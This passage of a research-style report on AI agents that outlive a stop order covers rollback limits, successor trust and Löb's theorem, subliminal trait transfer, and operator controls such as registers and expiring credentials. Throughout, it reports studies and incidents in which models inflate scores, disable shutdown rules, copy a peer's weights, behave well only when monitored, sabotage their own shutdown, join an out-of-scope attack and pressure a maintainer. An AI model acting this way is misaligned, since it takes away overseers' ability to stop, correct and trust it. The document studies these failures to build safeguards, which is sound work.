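Undoing also requires permission. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an experimental operating layer for agents, treats any compensating action as a new action that needs its own authorisation. This matters for the migration because revoking the agent's credential may stop its subagents, but would also disable any undo that relied on that credential. Restoring a saved copy of an agent can create the opposite problem. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of five agent frameworks showed that rollback could lead to double payments and unauthorised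 mail forwarding, and other researchers describe attacks in which restoring an agent also restores permissions it should no longer have.

Undoing work is even harder when several agents are working at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. In the retailer's case, one subagent copied the rows and another corrected them. If someone reverses the corrections while the second subagent is still running, it will find the mismatches again and make the same changes.

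In public reports, attempts to undo or recover an agent's work seldom succeed fully. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) graded the recovery features of 50 agent systems, of which 38 were tools and platforms for running agents and 12 were research prototypes. It found 128 public reports of somebody using such a feature in real work. The work recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, 45 attempts failed, and the rest were unclear. Rolling back the agent's own changes led to a full recovery in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved state did so in 1 of 27. Using logs led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports, and none of the 25 was an outright failure.

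These figures are not failure rates, because people mostly file reports when something has gone wrong, and 98 of the 128 cases rest only on posts in public bug trackers. Hapuarachchi is also a co-author of the RAC paper, and he had language models grade the evidence before he checked it himself. The individual cases are still instructive. One user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

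None of the 38 tools and platforms offered compensating actions for effects outside the system. Three of the research prototypes did, and their makers had measured how well they worked, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using them in real work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a similar gap in the research literature, where only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

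### Sorting the leftovers

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting an agent's actions before it takes them. An action is restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. It is compensable if a known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost. The next class covers actions that only a person or an outside process can put right, including changes to credentials. Irreversible actions include sending information to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

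Their experiments show why a saved copy isn't enough to undo an agent's work. An agent edited a text file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the saved copy, which erased the later edit in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later one when the two were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. In Git, a version-control program, a standard command for undoing the latest saved change removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's. In a database, the researchers changed a value back only if it still held what the agent had written. This reversed the agent's changes in rows nobody had touched since and left later changes alone.

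The trials used a few small, artificial files and databases, and no two people wrote at the same time. Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo is also a matter of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI, he agreed with 75 and thought 67 of the actions were harder to undo than the draft labels indicated.

The retailer's leftovers fall into three groups, shown here for the evening of the stop and the end of that week. This assumes that a colleague approved the code change on Thursday.

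| Leftover | Wednesday evening | Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Copied rows | Reversible, since nothing reads them yet | Compensable, since the website now saves new data among them |
| Corrected rows | Reversible if the subagent saved the old values, otherwise irreversible | The same, but only for rows nobody has changed since |
| Nightly job | Reversible, by cancelling it | Irreversible for the customer whose new address it overwrote, unless a backup exists |
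| Code change | Reversible, by closing it | Compensable, with a second change that switches the website back |
| Credential | Compensable, since staff can revoke it but not what it has already written | The same |
| Email to the newsletter firm | Irreversible as a message, compensable as a request | Compensable, if the firm agrees to switch back |

The three subagents are not in the table because stopping them undoes nothing. But they have to stop first, or they will keep changing the rows people are restoring. On Wednesday evening, the engineer can still easily cancel the nightly job and email a correction.

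## What does a system pass on to its successor?

Reversing the migration would not stop a successor from beginning the job again. Soares and colleagues required successors, like subagents, to obey shutdown commands. Whether a successor obeys them depends partly on how it came to exist.

When an agent copies itself, the copy runs on the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Any acceptance of shutdown in the weights therefore carries over exactly, as Thornley pointed out. Information outside the weights, such as the agent's instructions and its record of who may stop it, may not carry over. If the database agent hands over to a copy and its summary doesn't mention the engineer, the copy would respond to stop orders just as the original did, but it might not know that she is allowed to give them.

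An agent can also modify itself by rewriting its code or changing its goal. Hudson points out that changing an agent's goal can be thought of as shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. An agent that can modify itself needs a reason not to remove its acceptance of shutdown.

An agent can help train or choose the next model, for example by writing training data or grading candidates. The new model has different weights, so it accepts shutdown only if its training taught it to. The training may also teach it things nobody intended.

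### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Before one of these agents acts, it must prove, using a fixed system of mathematical rules called T, that the action meets its standard. Suppose the database agent's standard is that the engineer can still stop everything, and the agent wants to replace itself with a faster version that uses the same rules and standard. It must first prove that everything the new version does will meet the standard.

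The agent cannot check the new version's actions one by one. If it could predict them all, the new version would be no cleverer than the old one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle says that an agent must be able to trust its successor on general grounds, without knowing what it will do. The obvious argument has three steps:

1. The new version acts only when T proves that the action meets the standard.
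2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the new version does meets the standard.

The agent can prove the first step by reading the new version's code. But it does all its reasoning in T, so it would have to use T to prove the second step about T itself. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X, so T can't prove the second step unless it is inconsistent.

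To see why, let X be any claim, such as "deleting every customer record is harmless". Any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic contains a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then X".

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves L". Together, these give a proof of X.
2. T can follow that reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves X".
3. Now suppose T also trusts itself, so it proves "if T proves X, then X". Combined with the previous step, this gives "if T proves L, then X".
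4. But that sentence is L, so T has proved L. By the first step, it also proves X.

A system that trusts all its own proofs can therefore prove that deleting every record is harmless, along with anything else.

One way round this is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. If we add to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true, an agent using the enlarged system can approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can't approve another agent that uses T. A line of agents that starts with ten such assumptions runs out of them after ten generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

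Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the trust does not run out. In one, the agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as some number k is above zero, and each generation lowers k by one. We can see from outside that k could be as large as we like, but the agent can never prove that it is above zero. In the other, the agent ends up believing that a standard foundation of mathematics contains a contradiction. Both constructions avoid the theorem, but neither gives beliefs that anyone would want a real agent to have.

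If a few lines of code halt the successor whenever a signal arrives, the parent can prove that those lines work, and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to shutdown. This is a point in favour of Carey's small shutdown module. The theorem becomes a problem when the successor has to judge for itself whether an action leaves the engineer in control, or whether it may rewrite the module.

### Later answers

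Some researchers changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and presents two that stay consistent. Others replaced certainty with probability. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, but probabilistic reasoning partly avoids it. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents reasoning this way would trust their successors.

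Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

The simplest result assumes that the agent chooses its actions for every possible situation at once. Suppose one plan has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, and another has it only pretend to, then behave exactly as the rewired robot would. If the world rewards only behaviour, the two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and never has to trust a later version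 of itself.

Demski and colleagues' most developed result lets the agent decide one step at a time, knowing only that its later self will follow the same rule. It requires the strong assumptions that each modification can change only one later decision and that the agent knows how valuable its best later action will be without knowing which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

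Even without these assumptions, the conclusion would be too weak to ensure that the agent keeps accepting shutdown. It is only that the agent has no strict preference for changing itself, which still allows changes that don't affect its score. Deleting a utility indifference correction is one such change, as Armstrong and O'Rourke had noticed. An agent that trusts its successors also passes on its faults. For example, the 2015 agent could pass on its goal unchanged, and every later version would still have no reason to build machinery that stops.

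An agent may also change its goal because the change serves its current goal. Holtman's agent did this when it accepted free petrol cars in return for becoming a successor without the correction. Hudson calls this goal tampering. An agent is goal tampering if its best action would be different were a new goal never able to score higher, by the old goal's standards, than keeping the old one. Hudson claims that the early reward in the rewritten goal removes this incentive too.

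People could also check the changes a system makes to itself. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change should come with a proof, so that people can still prove things about the whole system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that self-reference causes failures that better tests cannot remove, and that the only remedy is to limit the computation, for example by allowing only a finite number of proposed changes. Both approaches suit programs whose intended behaviour people can specify exactly, but it is much harder to specify what "accepts shutdown" means for the weights of a language model.

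### The AI's own alignment problem

Thornley points out that an agent faces its own alignment problem when it trains another. This is true of any AI that wants its replacement to share its goal, whether or not the AI is neutral about shutdown.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60 units of value by its own goal if it carries on as it is. A stronger successor would achieve 200 if it learned that goal and 0 if it did not. Training the successor is worthwhile only if the chance that it learns the goal is above 0.3, so an AI that doubts its training methods enough will not train one.

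But developers often replace their models anyway. If they are about to install a new model with a 10% chance of sharing the AI's goal, not interfering is worth only 20 to the AI. It then gains by influencing the training whenever it could raise that chance above 10% while giving up little. The deterrent is therefore weakest when developers are already preparing a successor and the AI helps train it.

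The deterrent may stop an AI from deliberately building a successor that resists shutdown, but it does not give people control over the models they ask the AI to help train. Developers, like the AI, can't be sure what goal a new model will learn. A model that fails to learn the AI's goal won't necessarily learn the developers' goal, and it may not stop when anyone tells it to.

The AI may also have an advantage over its developers. If models trained on its writing pick up its traits, it could pass on its preferences without solving the alignment problem in general.

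### Learning from unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's traits can pass to another model through data that has nothing to do with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow their procedure:

1. They tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
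2. They discard any answer that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them.
3. They train a student, a fresh copy of the same model that has not seen the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They put 50 questions about animal preferences to the student, 100 times each, and count how often it mentions cats.

One student model replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In the 2025 experiments, the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that anyone can download, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

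One explanation, described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), is that the teacher's instruction works much like adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar addition during training. The same addition would presumably have a different effect in another model, which would explain why a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

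Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether more complicated traits can pass on in this way. In each experiment, the teacher and student started from the same Qwen model. The letter-counting student trained on ordinary answers to unrelated questions. The student that learned to predict a random network, a small program with randomly chosen settings, trained mostly on lists of words. The chess student trained only on numbers.

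| Trait | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting a random network's outputs (share of variation explained) | Almost no answers in the right format | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Trying to hack a chess game | 10.9% of games | 58.3% of games | Every game |

In the chess test, a model plays a strong chess program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. Students trained on numbers from unaltered teachers, or from teachers altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. The difference therefore came from the particular teacher, not from training on numbers.

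In another experiment, closer to the problem of orphaned agents, the teacher answered in French if the question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and on none of those with a man's name or no name. The student had partly learned a conditional rule, although its training data contained no names and no French. A habit of leaving subagents running would also be conditional, since it would show only when somebody stops the parent.

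### Would it happen to a real successor?

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains an add-on. Their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it did so in 1.0% of answers with a very small add-on, 50.4% with a medium one and 10.3% with a very large one. Removing the standard opening instruction when questioning the trained model reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They could not examine the GPT models in the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

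The strongest results in *Beyond Owls* also depended on how the student was trained. The student learned to predict the random network only when it trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words. When it trained on just the words the teacher chose, it did no better than always guessing the average. Dubiński and colleagues present their findings as proof that such transfer can happen, but leave open how often it does.

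Whether a trait passes on may depend on whether the successor comes from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers passed between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in both directions. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs, and most of the other figures fell. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

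*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared versions of the same model from different stages of its initial training. Traits passed only weakly between early versions, but transfer increased sharply late in training. Strong transfer required both the teacher and the student to be late versions.

The risk therefore seems greatest when developers make a successor by training an existing model further on its own output. A successor trained from scratch is better protected, although the wide range of subjects in most training data may weaken that protection. An AI may also influence a successor without writing any of its data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a method in which a teacher with a particular trait only scores existing examples, and researchers select the ones that agree with it.

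It is also unclear what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most studies use a teacher that loves something, so they can't show whether the student learns to love it too or only to mention it more often. Similarly, if the student of a teacher that resists shutdown mentioned shutdown more often, that alone would not show that the student resists it.

### Testing for deliberate influence

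These experiments show what a system can pass on by accident. Researchers gave the teachers their traits, and nothing suggests that the teachers chose to influence a successor. The cat instruction did tell the model to fill its answers with its love of cats, but the researchers produced the chess teacher by altering its internal activity.

To test whether a model is deliberately trying to influence its successor, developers could ask it to write the same kind of training data twice, telling it once that the data will train its replacement and once that the data is for something unrelated. They would then train a student model on each set. Accidental transfer should affect both students about equally, so a large difference between them would suggest a deliberate attempt. It would not prove one, since the model might just write more carefully for a replacement. A model that recognised the test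 could also avoid detection by writing the same data both times.

To test shutdown, the developers would need to measure what the students do as well as what they say about it. They could give each student a job that involves subagents, order it to stop halfway through, and count what is still running.

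## What do AI agents in use today leave running?

The number of agents such a test would find depends partly on the software that runs them. The same model might start a subagent that ends with its session in one product and an agent that runs every morning for months in another. Engineers decide what happens when a user disconnects, and letting work continue is often sensible, since few people want a six-hour job to stop because a laptop lost its connection.

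### Two kinds of agent in one product

Claude Code, one of the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, includes both kinds. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents*, the main agent receives a short description of each type of subagent and delegates when a task matches one. Subagents can start their own subagents, up to a depth limit. Anthropic also supplies a command that makes the main agent split one large change among 5 to 30 subagents.

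These subagents work within a single session, meaning one conversation between the user and the agent. When a subagent finishes, the software disconnects any tool servers it connected only for that subagent and removes scripts meant to run only while the subagent was active. This automatic cleanup covers only what the software itself set up. If a subagent had added the retailer's nightly job to the server's scheduler, the job would still run at two in the morning.

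A user can also give a subagent a memory directory that persists between conversations. The next subagent of that type starts with up to 200 lines of notes from it. If the subagent that corrects mismatched rows had wrongly noted that the old database is always right, a later one would start with the same mistake.

Background sessions are meant to keep running after the user disconnects. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes them as full conversations that a separate program, called the supervisor, keeps going without an open window. Typing the exit command or pressing the usual interrupt keys twice while connected to a session only disconnects the user. To end the work, the user has to give a stop command, stop the session from a list or shut down the computer. If the computer goes to sleep, the work resumes when it wakes.

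Someone used to older programs could easily type "exit" and wrongly assume everything had ended. If a user tries to leave an ordinary session while subagents or commands are still running in the background, the software warns them and offers to move the session to the background.

The session list shows every background session the user has started in any project, but it has no separate rows for subagents. If the retailer's database agent ran this way, the engineer would see one row for four working agents. Stopping the session should end its subagents, since they work within it, but the engineer could not confirm this from the list. A session that repeats a task on a schedule has a row with a countdown to its next run, but it notifies the user only when it needs an answer.

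Three other features could leave more behind than a user expects:

- One command copies a conversation into a new background session, along with the permissions the user granted during the original. The two then run independently, so stopping the original leaves the copy at work with the same permissions.
- If the user moves a session to the background without waiting for its subagents, they may start again from the beginning. A subagent that had already emailed the newsletter firm might email it twice.
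- Deleting a session from the list leaves its transcript on the computer, and the user can resume the conversation from there.

Users can forbid Claude to delegate by denying it the tool it uses to start subagents. But Claude Code also has a shell command that starts a background session, so an agent that can freely run shell commands may still be able to start other agents.

### Agents that exist without running

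Cloudflare, which runs other companies' software on its network, lets customers build agents that last for weeks or months. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes such an agent as a "durable identity" that runs only some of the time. After about two idle minutes, the agent goes to sleep and uses no computing power until a web request, an email, a call from another agent or a stored schedule wakes it. It then loads its saved data and carries on. Timers and unfinished requests to other services are lost when it sleeps or crashes, but its saved data and schedules remain.

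Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that manages a project. It assigns work to subagents, checks deadlines at nine every morning and updates its records every 30 minutes. Ending its process would presumably have the same effect as a crash, and the next scheduled check would start the agent again. To keep it stopped, an engineer would also have to remove the schedule and any other way of waking it.

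She might also have trouble finding it, because a list of running programs would miss any agent that is inactive at the time. Cloudflare calculates that if a company has 10,000 agents and each is active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment.

In *Prime Agent*, a background program manages every session, and subagents' sessions follow the same rules as their parent's. Each session is running, idle, or unloaded from memory but recoverable. Timed "heartbeats" can start new rounds of work without a user prompting them. A session with a goal can continue until the agent itself marks the goal complete, although another mode stops after a set number of turns, amount of text or length of time. Prime Agent's display, unlike Claude Code's, shows the whole tree of subagents, and a person can open any of them and give it new instructions.

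Work that continues after a user disconnects can also continue after it is no longer needed. If the retailer cancelled the migration and closed the project, neither Cloudflare's stored schedules nor Prime Agent's heartbeats could detect it. A product that ties subagents to a session avoids this problem but loses work whenever the session ends. Claude Code's warning leaves the choice to the user, which seems a reasonable compromise when a user is present to read it.

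### Agents that nobody removed

In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reported figures from Arrakis Security, which had examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. The idle agents kept their credentials and connections to company systems. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that in most companies nobody owns an agent, so nobody removes anything when people stop using it.

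The figures come from a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers may not be typical. The 60-day figure also includes agents that are working as intended, since an agent that runs once a quarter counts as dormant for about 30 of every 90 days. The 180-day figure excludes quarterly agents, so it is the better estimate of neglect, though an agent that prepares annual accounts would still count as dormant. Reid and colleagues' account of orphaned subagents independently supports Baron's explanation, but not his company's percentages.

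These figures also don't show how many agents are orphaned. An orphan that is still editing customer records has run recently, so it would be among the 24% that count as active. A dormant agent does nothing, but its access remains, as the credential did in the retailer's case, so it matters whether anything can start it. According to Arrakis, outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19 of every 100 enabled agents, by sending a message to a web address that does not check who sent it. Across all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, so dormant agents seem to be about as exposed as the rest. In addition, 19% of the agents used keys that never expire.

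### Do models protect other agents?

Defaults and neglect explain all of these leftovers, but another worry is that a model might deliberately keep another agent running. In 2026, Potter and colleagues tested eight models for this, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. Each model worked on tasks for an invented company, and doing a task properly would cause a second AI agent, its peer, to be shut down or deleted. A supplement to their follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models in defiance of user instructions*, gives the six tasks.

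| Task | What happens to the peer if the model does it properly | How the model could protect the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances | It gets a C for losing money, which triggers shutdown | Give a better grade |
| Score 20 of its answers | Its score is too low and the company shuts it down | Inflate the score |
| Score its answers, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Switch off the shutdown rule |
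| Score its answers and shut it down if it fails, with or without monitoring | The model shuts it down | Follow the rules only when monitored |
| Move files from 2025 or later off a server that is about to close | The company deletes its weights, which date from 2024 | Move the weights too |
| Delete files from a server that is about to close | The model deletes its weights | Copy the weights elsewhere |

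The prompt did not mention protecting a peer, as Dawn Song, who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The models only had a record of how well the peer had cooperated with them in earlier games, summed up as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models protected the peer in some runs, even when they recognised it as uncooperative. They did so more often for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%, though that figure is not typical. They also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

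An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models with 50 runs for each combination of task and trust score. For most tasks, it confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more, but it did not reproduce the size of the difference. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues then reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got results that differed from their published ones. The replicators suspect that something changed inside Google's service.

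The replicators also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as the AI peer. This counts against the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to one another. The models may be lenient towards anyone who stands to lose a lot from a bad report, although a lenient grader still undermines a shutdown rule.

Other results in the replication make it hard to generalise. More reasoning before acting made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often, but had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Among five sizes of Qwen3.5, smaller models tended to protect their peers more often, which fits poorly with the idea that the behaviour requires a capable, scheming model. Across three successive training stages of the small model OLMo-3-7B, the total rate hardly changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. However, the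 model copied its peer's weights less often and more often behaved well only when monitored, so a developer who tested only for copying would have concluded that training had nearly solved the problem.

The prompts are another reason for caution. Every task in the default set-up ended by telling the model that it could not ask for clarification and did not need permission, which may encourage it to act on its own judgement. In the file-deletion task, a careful human administrator might also save a valuable model before wiping the disk. The follow-up includes controls for both problems. One removes the instructions about acting alone, and another replaces the peer's weights with a customer transaction database. If a model rescues the database as readily as the weights, it is probably protecting valuable files rather than a peer. The behaviour also appeared in two real coding tools, Gemini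 CLI and OpenCode, so it doesn't depend entirely on the artificial test environment.

None of the models had created its peer or given it work, so the experiments do not show that a parent agent would protect its own subagents. But they give some reason to check, because a subagent that has worked well with its parent resembles the cooperative peers, which the models protected most often. If the retailer's engineer asked the database agent to judge which of its three subagents to stop, its task would be much like the one the models had in the experiment.

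By contrast, Palisade Research tested whether models resist their own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and the most resistant, Grok 4, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, according to ScienceAlert (2025). According to BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, Palisade's researchers suspect a drive to finish the task, while researchers at Google DeepMind blame ambiguous instructions, so neither group thinks the models were trying to survive.

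### Does any real case show intent?

Some AI evaluations in 2026 affected outside systems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that one of its models had published a software package during an evaluation and that the package had run on 15 outside systems. In the same month, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Help Net Security's summary of an investigation by the research organisation METR.

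The package is a clear example of a residual effect, because ending the evaluation would not have removed it from other people's computers once they were running it. A package can spread this way whether or not the model that published it intended it to, so the number of systems it reached is not evidence about the model's intent.

The Hugging Face case has better evidence, because investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Some agents expressed ethical concerns, made minor changes to their approach and kept taking part. If the recorded reasoning reflects how they decided, they knowingly exceeded their task. The replication of the peer experiments found something similar in Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, it acknowledged in its reasoning that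 it was going against its instructions and gave a justification, although another language model classified the reasoning.

In one case from ordinary use, an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic cites the case as a warning sign alongside its own simulations of 14 models from six developers. It designed those simulations to provoke misaligned behaviour, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

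In these cases, agents chose to do things that people would have forbidden, and some of the effects could outlast the agents. Their recorded reasons were finishing a task, following other agents and winning an argument. None of the cases shows an agent starting other agents so that its work would survive a stop order. In the closest case, models copied a peer's weights off a server that was due to be shut down, but this happened in a simulated company, and the models had not created the peer.

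## How can operators make sure that stopping one agent stops everything it started?

When the retailer's engineer presses stop, she doesn't need to know why three subagents are still running. She needs to find them and make them stop. Reid and colleagues, who describe this case of a terminated supervisor in their August 2026 study, recommend three controls:

- Recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop order passes it on to its subagents.
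- A time limit on every agent's life, so that an orphan eventually shuts down by itself.
- Ceilings on how many subagents can run at once, how often they can call other services and how much computing power they can use.

Ceilings limit how much damage orphans can do in an hour, but not how long they can keep doing it. Under a ceiling of ten concurrent agents, an agent can start a replacement and exit, and the replacement can do the same, so the work can continue indefinitely without exceeding the limit.

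### A register and a stop order

To stop every agent, operators have to know which agents exist. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running instance its own lasting identity, even when several are identical copies, linking each identity to a named person who answers for it, and logging every handoff. If the log also records which agent started each instance, the engineer could look up the database agent and find its three subagents and anything they had started in turn.

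The register misses agents that start by another route, such as a script or Claude Code's shell command for background sessions. One remedy is to give credentials only to registered agents. An unregistered subagent then cannot open the database unless its parent shares a key. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* mentions Infisical, a tool that gives agents access on demand without showing them the credentials, so they have no key to share.

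With a register, a stop could work like this:

1. The engineer marks the database agent as stopped, and the register refuses any new agents below it.
2. The platform sends a stop order to every agent in the tree.
3. It reads the register again, in case a subagent was starting another agent when the order went out.
4. After a short delay, in which each agent can finish the batch it is on, it revokes their credentials.
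5. It confirms that each program has exited.

In Reid and colleagues' version of recursive shutdown, the parent agent sends the shutdown orders. This fails if the parent crashes or somebody kills it before it has sent them. It is safer for the platform to send the orders, because the platform is still running after the parent has stopped.

### Authority that narrows

The retailer's database agent held a credential for writing to both databases and let all three subagents use it. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on less authority than it has, and only what the task needs. Under that rule, the copying subagent could only read the old database and write to the new one. The subagent rewriting the website would have no access to either. The subagent correcting rows could read both but write only to the new one. Even a subagent the engineer never found would then be unable to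 damage the old records.

An agent can get round such limits by asking another agent with the necessary access to act for it. The subagent working on the website could ask the copying subagent to change a row, and it would probably comply, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a request. Reid and colleagues call this confused deputy failure. They propose checking authority at every sensitive action instead of once at the start of the job, and asking each time whether the person behind the request has approved the action.

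The same check makes stopping much easier. If the database checks the register before every write, marking the parent as stopped blocks all further writes by the parent and its subagents, even if no subagent has received an order to stop. This works only for systems that make the check. The retailer can build it into its own database, but an outside service may accept any valid key without checking whether its holder should still be working.

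### When an agent cannot hear the order

Suppose a lead agent has three subagents, and each of those has started two more, which makes ten agents in all. An engineer stops the lead just after one of the subagents has lost its network connection. If the stop order passes down the tree from agent to agent, it doesn't reach the disconnected subagent or the two agents below it, so three agents keep working. If the platform contacts every registered agent directly, only the disconnected one keeps working.

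No stop order can reach that agent, and an agent that does receive one might ignore it. Operators can instead cut off something the agent needs. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests sending agents' tool calls through a gateway, which can check for warning signs such as repeated refusals or sudden jumps in the number of calls. Closing the gateway would stop those calls even if the agent ignored stop orders. Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire after a set time.

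An agent with an expiring credential loses access unless somebody renews the credential, so nobody has to reach the agent to end its access. How soon the agent loses access depends on who can renew credentials and for how long.

Suppose credentials last 15 minutes, and the engineer stops the lead at noon, just after it gave its three subagents fresh credentials. None of the other nine agents can be reached. If each agent can issue fresh 15-minute credentials to its own subagents while its own is valid, the three subagents can do so just before 12:15, and the six agents below them can work until 12:30. If instead no credential may outlast the one held by the agent that issued it, all of them expire by 12:15.

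| | Every new credential lasts 15 minutes | No credential outlasts its parent's |
|---|---|---|
| Three subagents can act until | 12:15 | 12:15 |
| Six agents below them can act until | 12:30 | 12:15 |
| Most work possible after the stop | 3 × 15 + 6 × 30 = 225 agent-minutes | 9 × 15 = 135 agent-minutes |
| A tenth generation, if agents could go on creating others, could act until | 14:30 | 12:15 |

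If every new credential lasts 15 minutes, each generation of agents adds another 15 minutes. Without a depth limit, there is no time after which the engineer can be sure that everything has lost access. A depth limit would limit the total time, but only if agents can't issue credentials to agents they didn't create. Otherwise, the two agents below a subagent could keep renewing each other's access forever without creating any new agents.

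Tying each agent's credential to its parent's works at any depth, but subagents could still work until the lead's credential expires. If that credential lasted a day, they could work for up to a day after the stop. The service that renews the lead's credential must also check the register, so that a program using the lead's identity cannot renew it after the engineer has stopped the lead. The time limits that Reid and colleagues recommend for agents' lives must also be tied to the parent's, since a subagent with a fresh limit could outlive its parent and start another subagent with a fresh limit.

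The rule also gives people some control over successors. If the lead hands its job to a successor and exits, the successor's credential expires when the lead's would have. To continue after that, the successor needs a new credential from the issuing service, which could require a person's approval.

Shorter-lived credentials reduce the delay further, but if they lasted one minute, the ten agents would need at least 600 renewals an hour instead of 40. Any failure of the renewal service lasting more than a minute would also stop all ten, and some might be halfway through a batch of rows.

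When an agent's credentials expire, it loses access, but its program keeps running and can do anything that needs no credential. Expiry also doesn't stop work that runs under another account. If the server's scheduler runs the retailer's nightly job with the server's own permissions, the job will still copy the old records. Scheduled jobs therefore need their own entries in the register, with the agent that created them listed as the parent.

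The register is also limited to one organisation. If the newsletter firm used an agent to handle the retailer's request, the retailer could not list that agent or revoke its credential. Reid and colleagues describe arrangements in which several organisations agree on common obligations and share systems for identifying agents. A promise to pass on stop requests would fit well in such an agreement. On the open internet, where no such agreement exists, the retailer can only ask the firm to stop its agent.

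### Retiring an agent

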